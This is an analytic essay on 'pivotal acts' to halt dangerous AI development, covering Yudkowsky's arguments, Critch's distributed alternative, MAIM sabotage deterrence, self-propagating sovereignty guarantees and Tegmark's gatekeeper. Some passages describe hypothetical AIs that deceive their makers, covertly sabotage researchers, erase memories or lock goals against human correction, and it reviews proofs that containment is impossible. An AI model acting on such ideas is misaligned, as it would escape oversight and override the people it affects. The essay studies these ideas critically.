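4. The AI cannot learn by trial and error, since nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning the world's GPUs. It must apply what it learned in safe training to a dangerous task that it has never performed.
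5. An AI able to do all this is also able to kill everyone or make itself more dangerous. Like a reactor core, it is safe only for as long as its design keeps it so.

The step from 1 to 2 is too quick. Some tasks that are beyond people require tedious work rather than genius. A large number of AI inspectors, each no cleverer than a competent auditor, could read every chip factory's shipping records and electricity bills, which no human agency has the staff to do. Yudkowsky could answer that the rivals would have large numbers of AIs too, and that good auditors still need someone to act on their reports. That answer works against a laboratory acting alone, but less well against governments, which already have police.

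Step 3 does not account for the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line even if no mathematician could have discovered it. Yudkowsky accepts this, and Arbital describes an AI so tightly confined that it can only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. He doesn't know of a theorem whose proof would save the world, but he told Ngo that he would be extremely interested if someone found one. For now, then, the step holds for plans that intervene in the physical world, because nobody can verify line by line what a new kind of self-replicating machine will do once it is in the air.

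Step 5 depends on whether dangerous abilities develop together. Ngo suggested that an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being far less inclined to pursue goals in it, perhaps because people trained it mainly to answer questions. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, and that the thinking needed to solve really hard problems overlaps with the thinking needed to outwit people. Both were extrapolating from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Whether these abilities develop together depends on what training produces, so an argument about the concept of intelligence will not settle it.

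So the argument makes a safe and sufficient act look unlikely without ruling it out. Its best support is that people have searched for one and found none, though few people have searched. When a commenter proposed disabling rival projects with electromagnetic pulses, Yudkowsky answered that it would not work, but that he would speak differently about pivotal acts if it did.

### From one act to permanent enforcement

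When someone proposed dropping a nuclear weapon on every semiconductor factory on Earth, Yudkowsky said he would not call that pivotal, because people would still know how to make chips. He argued that a generation later they would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would allow the old chips to run an AGI, and the world would be back where it started. His critic replied that if AI were about to kill everyone within two years, an extra ten years would multiply the time for alignment research by at least five.

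Yudkowsky said that a swarm of tiny machines would count as a pivotal act if it melted the GPU farms and then prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development indefinitely "pending an unlock". But the second half of this act requires continuing enforcement, which makes it something like a Nanny with very few duties. The machines have to stay in place, inspect whatever people build and decide what is prohibited. Whoever controls the unlock decides when the ban ends.

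Other commenters quickly found ways around it. Ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs. Engineers could study which features the machines detect and design an AI chip without them. Volunteers could train a model over the internet on thousands of home computers. One defender replied that an AI able to do all this could also do whatever else was needed to keep the ban in force. It probably could, but each further step is a new task that its makers did not specify at the start.

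Better algorithms would also force the enforcer to tighten the rule. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years. If a dangerous training run takes 10,000 GPUs today, the same rate of improvement would reduce that to about 230 in seven years and about five in fourteen. Yudkowsky thought that great powers that controlled the chips might cope with this for seven years, but worried that an entirely new approach to AI would then force them to lock down individual GPUs. A limit of one networked GPU would remain effective through a lot of algorithmic progress, but not an unlimited amount.

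This weakens the case for a task-limited AI. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might be safer because it would finish its task for good, with limited effort and in a limited time. An enforcer has to keep working as long as people keep inventing, and the effort grows as they get better at evading it. It also can't be switched off without ending the ban, whereas an AI that copies strawberries can be switched off once the plate is full.

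The builders could avoid the difficulty by using the AI only to gain a head start, then handing enforcement to people. They would need a government's support, and Yudkowsky said he did not see how they would get it in anything like the current world. He doubted that the owners of any big laboratory, or the governments with authority over them, would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act.

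### How much time would it buy?

Even if enforcement were perfect, its makers would still have to decide what to do next, and a contributor to LessWrong argued that they might have to decide in a hurry. The contributor assumed a nearly ideal case, in which an AI shuts down all competing projects, uploads a team of designers, keeps them sane, and makes sure that any later AI pursues exactly the goal they choose. The remaining danger is that the designers choose a terrible goal. They may also face "internal time pressure", which comes from within the arrangement and persists after the rivals have gone.

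The contributor imagines that the UN Security Council authorises such an AI and that a world electorate has to pick the goal of its more powerful successor quickly. All but one of the proposals would turn out well. The exception adds up everyone's preferences after rescaling them so that each person's vary by the same amount. Nobody has noticed that this seemingly fair method would produce an AI that gently reduces both suffering and the population until, after a few dozen generations, humanity dies out without minding. A simulated judge can veto the result as a safeguard, but the simulation happens to produce someone too anxious to object. If the electorate chooses this proposal before anyone finds the flaw, humanity will still die out, even though the enforcer prevented an earlier extinction.

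The contributor stipulates both the hurry and the hidden flaw, so the story shows that this could happen but not that it is likely. Still, there are plausible reasons for haste. Some voters will be dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and a faction with a majority may want to act while it still has one. The uploaded researchers might be under the most strain. At 10,000 times normal speed, they would live through about 190 years in a week, nearly the full term of Goertzel's Nanny. Serious conflicts could develop among the fifty of them in that time.

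The contributor had originally called this a "pivotal act AI" that might not buy much time. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Martin Randall pointed to Arbital's uploading example, which counts as a pivotal act even though the researchers may fail. Wentworth accepted the correction, but the contributor changed the title for another reason. A pivotal act is good by definition, and the AI in the scenario might do more harm than good by making it easier for someone to impose a terrible goal.

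Another commenter noted that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. This makes the term a flawed guide to action, because the definition depends on the outcome, and a laboratory about to disable its rivals would know only what it intended and expected.

A delay therefore needs a plan for using it. In the discussion under Raemon's post, one commenter said that six years would be enough if you had a plan sure to succeed in that time, but preferred an act that lasts as long as necessary, because research seldom keeps to a schedule. Raemon reported that people who had talked only of buying time tended to answer "oh" when he told them they needed a second step.

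### Acts that force nobody to stop

Ngo proposed a different pivotal act, using an AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. If it found a cheap and reliable method, its makers could publish it, and competitors might adopt it voluntarily. Yudkowsky replied that this would take a more dangerous AI than melting GPUs would, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI that designed tiny machines might never need to think about people. He said that if you could trust an AI with alignment research, it would make more sense to use a lower level of alignment technology for some other act first.

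Ngo treated this as one of their central disagreements. Yudkowsky's ranking seems right if the AI has to solve the whole problem alone. It seems weaker if the AI works on many small parts under human supervision. But that approach takes time and does nothing to slow a rival who ignores the results.

Making people more intelligent is a gentler route. Yudkowsky has said in an interview that alignment will not be solved in a few years and that he would hope for something like this. But breeding or engineering people clever enough to solve alignment would presumably also take more than a few years, and someone would have to hold off rival projects in the meantime. Mayer offers "omniscient ML researchers" as a pivotal act without a single controlling authority, presumably because researchers who fully understood the danger would not need an enforcer. This example shows that the definition of a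 pivotal act does not require coercion, but nobody knows how to make researchers omniscient.

A commenter on Raemon's post would rather drop the concept altogether, arguing that it creates an artificial gap between pivotal and ordinary actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with layers of protection, so that a failure in one place does not spread. A special forces team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but no one would design a safety system around such raids. The commenter also expected some pressure towards well-aligned systems even without heroic actions, because developers may find that such systems perform and sell better.

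A defender of the term replied that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from here to a good future. On this view, general rules about complex systems don't help with an event that has never happened before. The critic had claimed that most safety comes from sources other than heroism, but not that heroism never works.

Some arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent and that ten independent measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce it to about 5 per cent, although none of them would count as pivotal alone. But the measures might all fail for the same reason, for instance if a single laboratory ignored them all. Layers of protection also work best when the plant survives the first failure, and Yudkowsky thinks the world would not survive its first. Raemon's compromise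 is sensible. People who dislike the idea can avoid the term without diluting its meaning, but they still need to explain how their small measures would together end the danger.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares advocate now

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, now want governments to ban superintelligent AI internationally, instead of relying on a laboratory to perform a pivotal act. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Harris (2025) discussed with them in *Can We Survive AI?* why they believe a superintelligent AI would necessarily end humanity. If they are right, a company that builds one to stop its competitors will kill everyone. MIRI has drafted an international agreement that states would enforce.

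Yudkowsky's plan has changed more than his theory. In 2021 he told Ngo that no act within human power appeared to be sufficient, so somebody had to use an AGI. He now asks people to stop AGI development themselves, before anyone has an AGI. His old warning still applies, because a ban on today's large developers only postpones the deadline if chips and algorithms keep improving. Governments would also need a plan for the years they gained, as would a laboratory that used a swarm of machines to stop its rivals.

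## How rivals would respond to a plan to shut them down

A laboratory that intends to disable its competitors would need years of hiring, fundraising and research to build an AI that could do so. Competitors and foreign governments might discover the plan in the meantime and react to it. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act mostly concerns what the AI must do once it exists. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that the plan could do enough harm before the AI exists to outweigh the benefit of the act, or to prevent the act altogether.

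### Harm before the act

Critch objects to using AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. By force he means any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips without hurting anyone, using an AI-written media campaign to turn the law against them, and demonstrating power and then ordering them to shut down "or else".

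He expects such a plan to damage the institution that adopts it. Its staff must be willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions will not want to work with it. As the institution grows and its staff changes, the sense of "us against the world" weakens. New employees who voice ordinary opinions start to look like outsiders, and their colleagues wonder who might betray the plan. If the team eventually builds a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, which will make it harder to judge well whether the AI is safe.

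Critch's follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), adds that employees who would destroy other people's property for the greater good might do the same to their employer. An employee with a different idea of the greater good could walk out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against the company.

News of the plan gets out, if only because employees change jobs, and competitors learn that the laboratory is willing to attack them. They may fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and injure people. They will also be more desperate to build AGI first and more willing to take risks, and some might prepare a pivotal act of their own.

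These are only predictions. Critch wrote that no successful laboratory seemed to hold such a plan, so he had no cases to examine. One commenter doubted that one would speed up the race much, because companies already have plenty of reasons to hurry. This is a fair point about commercial pressure, but a company that comes second in a commercial race can still sell its products, which it could not do if a rival melted its chips. Fear of an attack also gives competitors a reason to hide their work or strike first, which commercial rivalry mostly does not.

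Another commenter asked what the laboratory would do after melting the world's GPUs. Every government would regard it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. To survive, the laboratory would need an AI that could defeat all their armed forces, and to maintain the ban it would more or less have to become a government itself. A defender suggested that AI-driven propaganda might achieve the same end without angering anyone. But a laboratory that could persuade every government to obey it would also be ruling them, and they would have good reason to stop it if they found out in time.

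### Does the laboratory have to do it alone?

Critch says he has heard the same argument for a pivotal act from dozens of people. They argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy everyone else's hardware.

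Critch accepts both premises, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". He thinks the original wording wrongly assumes that only the group with the AGI could stop the others. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

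He would like humanity to have a way of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country develops one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build such weapons themselves. They would have to trust an AI to carry out a huge intervention in the world when it might be deceiving them, and their competitors would have to live with the threat.

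The best reply to Critch's hope for regulation came from a commenter who pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, although everyone knows what a plague is and no giant industry depends on the work. The commenter doubted that governments would do better with AI, where the dangers are harder to see and the profits much larger. About a year later, the commenter conceded that events had weakened this argument somewhat, since governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI research. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees, which followed a run of hacking incidents, also fits Critch's prediction, though it fell far short of a call for a ban.

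The commenter also complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting every major government to act. The commenter thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even allowing for other players' reactions. Critch answered that people who make this comparison look at the act and ignore the intentions that lead up to it. This is not quite fair to the commenter, who had allowed for those reactions. But the commenter gave no reason for so large an increase, and a rival that discovered the plan early and struck first could reduce the chance of success to almost nothing.

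Someone else proposed a compromise in which a laboratory would build a safe AGI, ask governments to stop the other projects, and disable those projects itself only if governments failed. The proposer admitted that this could easily amount to the original plan, depending on how soon the laboratory gave up on governments. Competitors would have the same worry, since they would know that the laboratory was preparing to attack them and that it alone would decide when to do so.

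### A pivot spread over many actors

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing weak enough to be safe could stop every dangerous project by itself. He takes this as a reason not to look for a single act. He focuses instead on the "pivotal outcome", a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path, and thinks many actors could bring it about in stages through what he calls a pivotal process.

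Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. But one company could design the emitters, another could build them, and several governments could install them in their own territory. Critch thinks dividing the work this way would be safer because the world would not change all at once, and easier in some ways because no one would have to recruit staff who think like villains or keep alarming everyone else. He does not claim that humanity will manage the coordination, and he leaves open whether this outcome would be enough.

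Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening than melting GPUs only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. These questions are hostile but reasonable. Distributing the work among many institutions makes each step less alarming, but a network that covers only willing countries leaves the others free to build what they like.

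The emitters also caused a long argument about engineering. A commenter who builds hardware and software systems thought that careful designers could protect the alarm system from hackers, partly by having people review each alarm. It was much less clear what the system should detect, since "rogue AI" hardly describes a recognisable pattern of behaviour. An imprecise detector would shut down harmless computers everywhere if it were quick to fire, and would probably miss the rogue AI if it were slow to fire. A precise detector would need updating for new kinds of AI, and every update would give an attacker another way in. Firing at a suspected rogue AI in Russia or China could also look like an act of war.

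The doubt about time came mainly from people who expect the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless someone intervenes. One of them pointed out that harm can follow a plan even if the plan itself is unlikely to cause it. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Likewise, a careful laboratory that waits for a dozen governments to agree may do no harm itself and still lose to a careless one. The commenter feared that involving more actors would bring "design by committee" and delay the projects that took safety most seriously.

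Defenders of the process answered that many small changes can add up. A policy that persuaded a fifth of developers each year to take safety seriously could matter a great deal, even though it wouldn't count as pivotal. This argument works only if AI improves gradually enough for the changes to accumulate. In the same discussion, an advocate of pivotal acts estimated a 2 to 5 per cent chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a process. A critic gave about the same odds that it will be a deliberate pivotal act. Neither explained how they arrived at their numbers.

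Critch is more convincing about the harms of planning a pivotal act, because people who favour one tend to start their analysis when the AI is ready and leave out what happens before then. But he has not shown that his alternative exists. The immune system is a placeholder for a process he hasn't specified, and as another commenter pointed out, its advantages don't matter if no actual process leads to a safe outcome.

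### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments can respond to a threat with much more than distrust, and they may not distinguish a company's plan from its country's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might well treat an American company's announced plan to disable all its competitors as American policy.

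*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which no state attacks first because it fears retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence can expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has little reason to try.

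A state would start with covert sabotage, which its rival might not even notice, and could escalate to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on the project's facilities are a last resort, since they could start a war. Each step is riskier for the attacker and harder for the target to ignore.

A laboratory that performs a pivotal act removes everyone else's ability to build AGI and keeps its own, whereas under MAIM every major power can stop every other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is otherwise critical of the idea, notes that such deterrence would slow both sides down, while a race speeds them up. MAIM is also closer to an ongoing ban than to a single act, because it works only while the threat remains believable.

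Deterrence through sabotage depends on states being able to see what their rivals are building, damage it, and recognise when a project becomes intolerable. Without that last ability, they will attack harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (Hendrycks directs the center) recommends clear escalation protocols, transparent AI infrastructure, and building data centres away from cities, presumably so that an attack would kill fewer people.

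Each of the three conditions could easily fail. A foreign intelligence service can probably find most large data centres, but a more efficient training method could make a small one dangerous.

AI projects may not stay vulnerable to sabotage either. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a well-funded, possibly state-backed project could become very resistant to cyberattacks, and that better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder. Without these milder options, a state that wanted to stop its rival could only threaten to fire missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. The rival might not believe the threat, and the state would have to choose between starting a war and accepting a superintelligence it could not control.

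Rivals may find it hardest to recognise the trigger, because AI capabilities tend to grow gradually. Anthropic's claim in November 2026 to have met its own threshold was based on expected future models. A foreign general reading that claim would have to decide whether the dangerous moment had passed, had just arrived or was still a year away. States may wait too long for certainty, or act on suspicion and attack a company that is only writing software faster.

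In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents write that the United States must make clear that it will retaliate against any destabilising AI project by a rival, especially one that aims at superintelligence. They also recommend expanding America's cyberattack capabilities. But they describe MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage", which fits poorly with the word "mutual". A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States meant to sabotage Chinese projects while protecting its own.

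Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) returned to the idea after months of debate in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They start by claiming that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would want to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good point, because showing that sabotage is dangerous does not show that states will refrain from it. It is unclear whether suspicious governments would agree on the measures.

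A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence seeks to organise such intervention through an institution. This could in principle make it clearer when to intervene, because members could agree in advance on what counts as a dangerous project and who decides. It could also make an attack look less like one country's bid for power. But the members with the most advanced AI would be judging their own projects, and they might ignore a decision they disliked.

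### An illustration: when would a rival strike first?

Some simple arithmetic shows how a declared plan and a promise could change a rival's decision. The rule is adapted from a model by Patell and Guest, but all the numbers are invented. A rival strikes first when

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the leading state will disable it, *V* is the loss it would then suffer, and *c* is the cost of striking, including the risk of a war. Let *V* be 100 and *c* be 10. The rival then strikes if it thinks that *p* is above 10 per cent.

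Suppose a rival sees a 40 per cent chance that the leader will obtain an AI able to disable it. To estimate its risk of being disabled, the rival multiplies this by the chance that the leader would use the AI in that way.

| What the leader has said | Chance it would use the AI | *p* | Expected loss | Does the rival strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 6% | 6 | No |
| It will shut down all rivals | 75% | 30% | 30 | Yes |
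| It withdraws the plan and makes a weak promise | 40% | 16% | 16 | Yes |
| It withdraws the plan and makes a credible promise | 20% | 8% | 8 | No |

The leader's technology is the same in every row. Announcing the plan is enough to make an attack worthwhile for the rival. A promise helps only if the rival believes enough of it, though it doesn't have to remove all doubt. Even the credible promise leaves the rival more worried than if the leader had never announced the plan.

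What the rival would lose by striking matters just as much. If it could sabotage the leader reliably and secretly, and would lose only 2 by doing so, it would strike in all four cases, including the one in which the leader had said nothing. If the leader protected its data centres so well that only a missile attack would work, and the rival would lose 60 by launching one, the rival would not strike in any of the four. Better protection might therefore prevent a war, but a rival that expected it would have a reason to attack before it was in place.

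This arithmetic assumes that a strike always works. If a strike had a 25 per cent chance of success, striking against the declared plan would save the rival only 7.5 on average, less than the 10 it would lose by striking. The rule also assumes that governments calculate calmly, but they may not when they think their survival is at stake.

### A promise that rivals could believe

Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, study what the United States could do to make such a promise credible. They define "trampling" as using an overwhelming lead in AI to undermine another country's survival. A strategy of restraint means convincing adversaries that America would not trample them even if it easily could. Patell and Guest regard this as a way to protect America from a preventive attack rather than a favour to its adversaries. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust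 each other with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering how a state might earn that trust.

An ordinary promise is weak because the situation will change before anyone can test it. A fine that looks enormous now may be too small to deter a country with powerful AI from breaking its promise. Its leaders may change, or the same leaders may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. America's reputation would suffer if it broke its word, but its voters might not mind, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it.

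Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help either. An aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one does, because it is waiting for its chance to dominate. It will therefore spend as much as the peaceful state would. In Patell and Guest's model, any expense that deterred the aggressive state would also deter the peaceful one.

A better method is for the state to put at risk something it would lose only if it broke the promise. America could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If America attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that the chips might be worth less than what America would gain from domination, and that an America powerful enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force.

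They also consider a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. American developers could try to build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, such as inventing weapons that no other country could resist. Or they could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against another country's sovereignty, even when the American government asks. Developers already write documents on how their models should behave, and they could add respect for sovereignty to them.

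At present such a guarantee would give rivals little assurance. Nobody can reliably make an AI refuse every forbidden request, and someone with access to the model can cheaply undo its training. Rivals would also have to confirm that America had no secret AI not covered by the guarantee, which raises the same inspection problems as a treaty. Even an AI that refused every forbidden request might invent something for medicine or industry that the armed forces could turn into a weapon.

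The guarantee also has to hold for the next generation of AI. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a system that would never attack another country might still help to build one that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. If this worked every time, the guarantee would cover every later generation.

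Even a small chance of failure would add up over generations. Suppose the 40 per cent chance from the illustration still applies, the guarantee is perfect at first but has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing in each new generation, and a leader without it would certainly attack. After five generations, *p* is about 9 per cent and the rival still holds back, but after six it is almost 11 per cent and the rival strikes. If AI systems started to produce new generations every few months, the guarantee would hold the rival back for only a couple of years.

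That might sometimes be enough. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries may not be sure that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that America will get one, or that it would want to crush them. Each doubt lowers *p*, so the promise doesn't need to reassure them as much. Adversaries may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to hold until then. In the worst case, where adversaries are sure that America will win and wants to crush them, Patell and Guest think the measures they propose would probably be insufficient.

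A state could not easily combine such a promise with a pivotal act, because an AI that respected other countries' sovereignty would presumably refuse to wreck their data centres. America could make a narrower promise to stop foreign AI projects but leave foreign governments alone. But an AI that can disable every data centre in China can probably also disable the country's missile controls, and Chinese leaders would have to trust America not to go that far.

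The method of passing on the guarantee is also dangerous. It would restrict self-improvement by allowing an AI to build only successors that obey the same rule. Patell and Guest warn that people may need to change an AI's goals to correct its mistakes, and that this method would deliberately suppress their ability to do so. The Nanny's inhibition against modifying its goals creates the same difficulty, but here it would extend to every later generation. Patell and Guest also warn that the method could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles as easily as respect for sovereignty. A government could announce the guarantee to reassure its rivals and use the same method to install a rule that kept its own leaders in power.

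## Tegmark's gatekeeper: a superintelligence built only to prevent another

Competitors fear a pivotal act partly because whoever performs it keeps an AI of their own. An enforcer that served nobody and had only one job might frighten them less. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes such a machine, called the Gatekeeper, and credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre. Its only goal is "interfering as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence". Tegmark gives it a few paragraphs as one of a dozen possible futures and does not recommend it. Because the goal is so short, it clearly shows how hard it is to define what a ban forbids.

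### What the gatekeeper would do

Tegmark introduces the gatekeeper to fix a problem in another of his futures, which he takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. People have abolished property, robots make whatever anyone asks for, and everyone receives a guaranteed income. Nobody has built a superintelligence, for reasons the novel doesn't explain, and Tegmark doubts that this could last. Some of the inhabitants live almost entirely in virtual reality and regard their bodies as a distraction. They might well copy their minds onto computers, and it is unclear what would then stop them from enlarging those minds until they could improve themselves recursively. A superintelligence could emerge this way without any AI laboratory building it.

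The gatekeeper's builders would give it its goal at the start, in a form that survives its recursive self-improvement. It would then use the least intrusive surveillance it could devise to watch for rival projects. Its mildest response would be to spread ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers carried on anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work. The sabotage might go unnoticed, as in Tegmark's example of nanotechnology that erases the researchers' progress from their computers and their brains.

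The gatekeeper has one goal, whereas Goertzel's Nanny had seven, and it has no limit on its intelligence and no date for stepping down. Its designers would not have to define disease or scarcity for it, but they would have to keep its goal intact through radical self-improvement, a problem that Goertzel designed the Nanny to avoid.

The memory erasure counts as "little" interference only if interference means disruption that people notice. Most people would probably rather have an official close their laboratory than have their memories erased, because they could at least argue with the official.

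### The case for it and against it

Tegmark expects some religious people to support a gatekeeper because they object to building a machine with godlike powers. This is an odd reason, since the gatekeeper would have those powers, though it would seldom use them. The better reasons are that people would stay in charge of their own future and that nobody could build a superintelligence that kills everyone.

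The gatekeeper also compares well with the human-run ban that Tegmark calls "1984", after Orwell's novel. He thinks people could give up technology on a broad scale only under a global totalitarian state, because any country that refused would slowly gain enough wealth and power to take over. A gatekeeper that kept to its goal could leave people free to vote, travel and publish almost anything.

Critics could object that a gatekeeper would permanently curtail humanity's potential. If spreading life through the cosmos requires a superintelligence, people might never leave the Solar System. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) imagines a world full of cyborgs and of helper robots slightly less intelligent than people, in which technological progress is "forever stymied". "Forever stymied" seems too strong, since vaccines and rockets have improved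 without superintelligence and could presumably go on improving. The ban would certainly rule out any technology that only a superintelligence could invent, but nobody knows how much that is. Tegmark suggests that people might remain in charge under a gatekeeper even as life spreads through the cosmos.

A more serious problem is that the gatekeeper would not try to stop people from causing great suffering or even from going extinct. Tegmark thinks the chance of an accidental nuclear war is probably above one in a thousand per year if people carry on as they are. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such war within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995 per cent. The gatekeeper would have no reason to prevent it, since the survivors would be unlikely to build a rival superintelligence.

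Tegmark's "protector god" would keep people in charge and also secretly look after them. It might avert a nuclear war, for example. But its designers would have to define human happiness, so they would lose the advantage of a short goal. Tegmark adds that it might hold back human technology to avoid detection. A gatekeeper that relied on secret sabotage would have the same reason to do so.

### Four ways to write the rule

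The gatekeeper cannot follow its goal until someone defines "another superintelligence". A phrase like "far exceeds the best humans" is clear enough for conversation, but a machine that acts on it needs a specific threshold. Its builders could try at least four kinds of rule for deciding what counts.

A rule based on **capability level** would ban any machine above a certain level of ability, so it comes closest to the stated goal. But a system could pass every test one day and improve itself far past the limit by the next, so the builders would have to set the limit well below superintelligence to leave a margin. Conn's slightly subhuman robots suggest a limit just under human level, which would forbid a machine as good at general medicine as an ordinary family doctor.

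The builders could instead ban the process of AI improving AI. The gatekeeper could then step in before a dangerous system existed. But it would have to ignore a superintelligence that people had designed entirely by themselves. It might also have to ignore an uploaded person who enlarged their own mind, depending on whether such a person counts as an AI. And it would forbid using one AI to find and repair dangerous flaws in another, which is work a cautious society would want done.

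A ban could be defined by a compute threshold, which requires no judgement about intelligence because the enforcer only has to count operations. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that favours AI tools over superintelligence, envisages caps of this kind and predicts that a large industry in smaller models would survive them. A cap would miss a dangerous system trained efficiently enough to stay under it, and would also forbid a huge model that only forecasts the weather.

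One of the Nanny's goals is a rule against threats to the enforcer. Such a rule forbids a great deal, including a reliable off switch for the gatekeeper and perhaps any encryption the gatekeeper cannot read. It can also be too narrow. The gatekeeper keeps improving, so after a century it might be so powerful that a new superintelligence posed no danger to it. The rule would then allow the new superintelligence, even though it could still enslave everyone on Earth.

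Some projects are hard to classify whichever rule the builders choose. The table shows how each rule, read literally, treats three of them.

| Project | Capability level | AI improving AI | Computation | Threat to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool that makes ordinary software run faster, including the software that trains AI | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A brain implant that makes people far more intelligent | Allowed if the rule covers only machines | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if they might outwit it |
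| A million weak AIs that together match a superintelligence | Allowed if the enforcer tests them singly | Allowed unless they work on AI | Allowed if each training run is small | Forbidden if they could resist it |

The software tool is usually harmless, although enough such improvements could let a small laboratory build a dangerous system. The implant might produce better doctors or the people who design a superintelligence. The million AIs are the most worrying case because each could pass inspection on its own. An enforcer could test them as a group, but it would first have to decide what counts as a group. That is hard because every company that uses AI already combines several programs, and most of the world's computers share one network.

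Combining the four rules has limited benefit, because reducing one kind of error increases the other. If the gatekeeper forbade every project that broke at least one rule, it would miss only dangerous projects that break none of the rules, but it would also forbid every harmless project that breaks any of them. If it acted only when a project broke all four, it would leave most harmless work alone but miss far more of the dangerous work.

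### What computability theory rules out

Even a superintelligence may need such crude rules, because there are mathematical limits on how well any computer can work out what a program would do by reading it.

The basic limit is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the limit to yes-or-no questions about a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints the number 7. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer correctly for all of them. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, and anyone can check, for example, whether it is longer than a thousand lines.

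Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that someone has a test that always tells correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program and its input. Write a second program that runs the first one in isolation and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people if the first one finishes, and only then.
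4. Applying the test to the second program would therefore reveal whether the first one finishes. This would solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so the test cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can be guaranteed to contain it. They treat displaying superintelligence as another property covered by Rice's theorem. They also warn that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, though the gatekeeper's whole job is to recognise them.

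The proof is sound but easy to overinterpret. An early version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle. The published paper says this only of "total containment", and says that an approximate test might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

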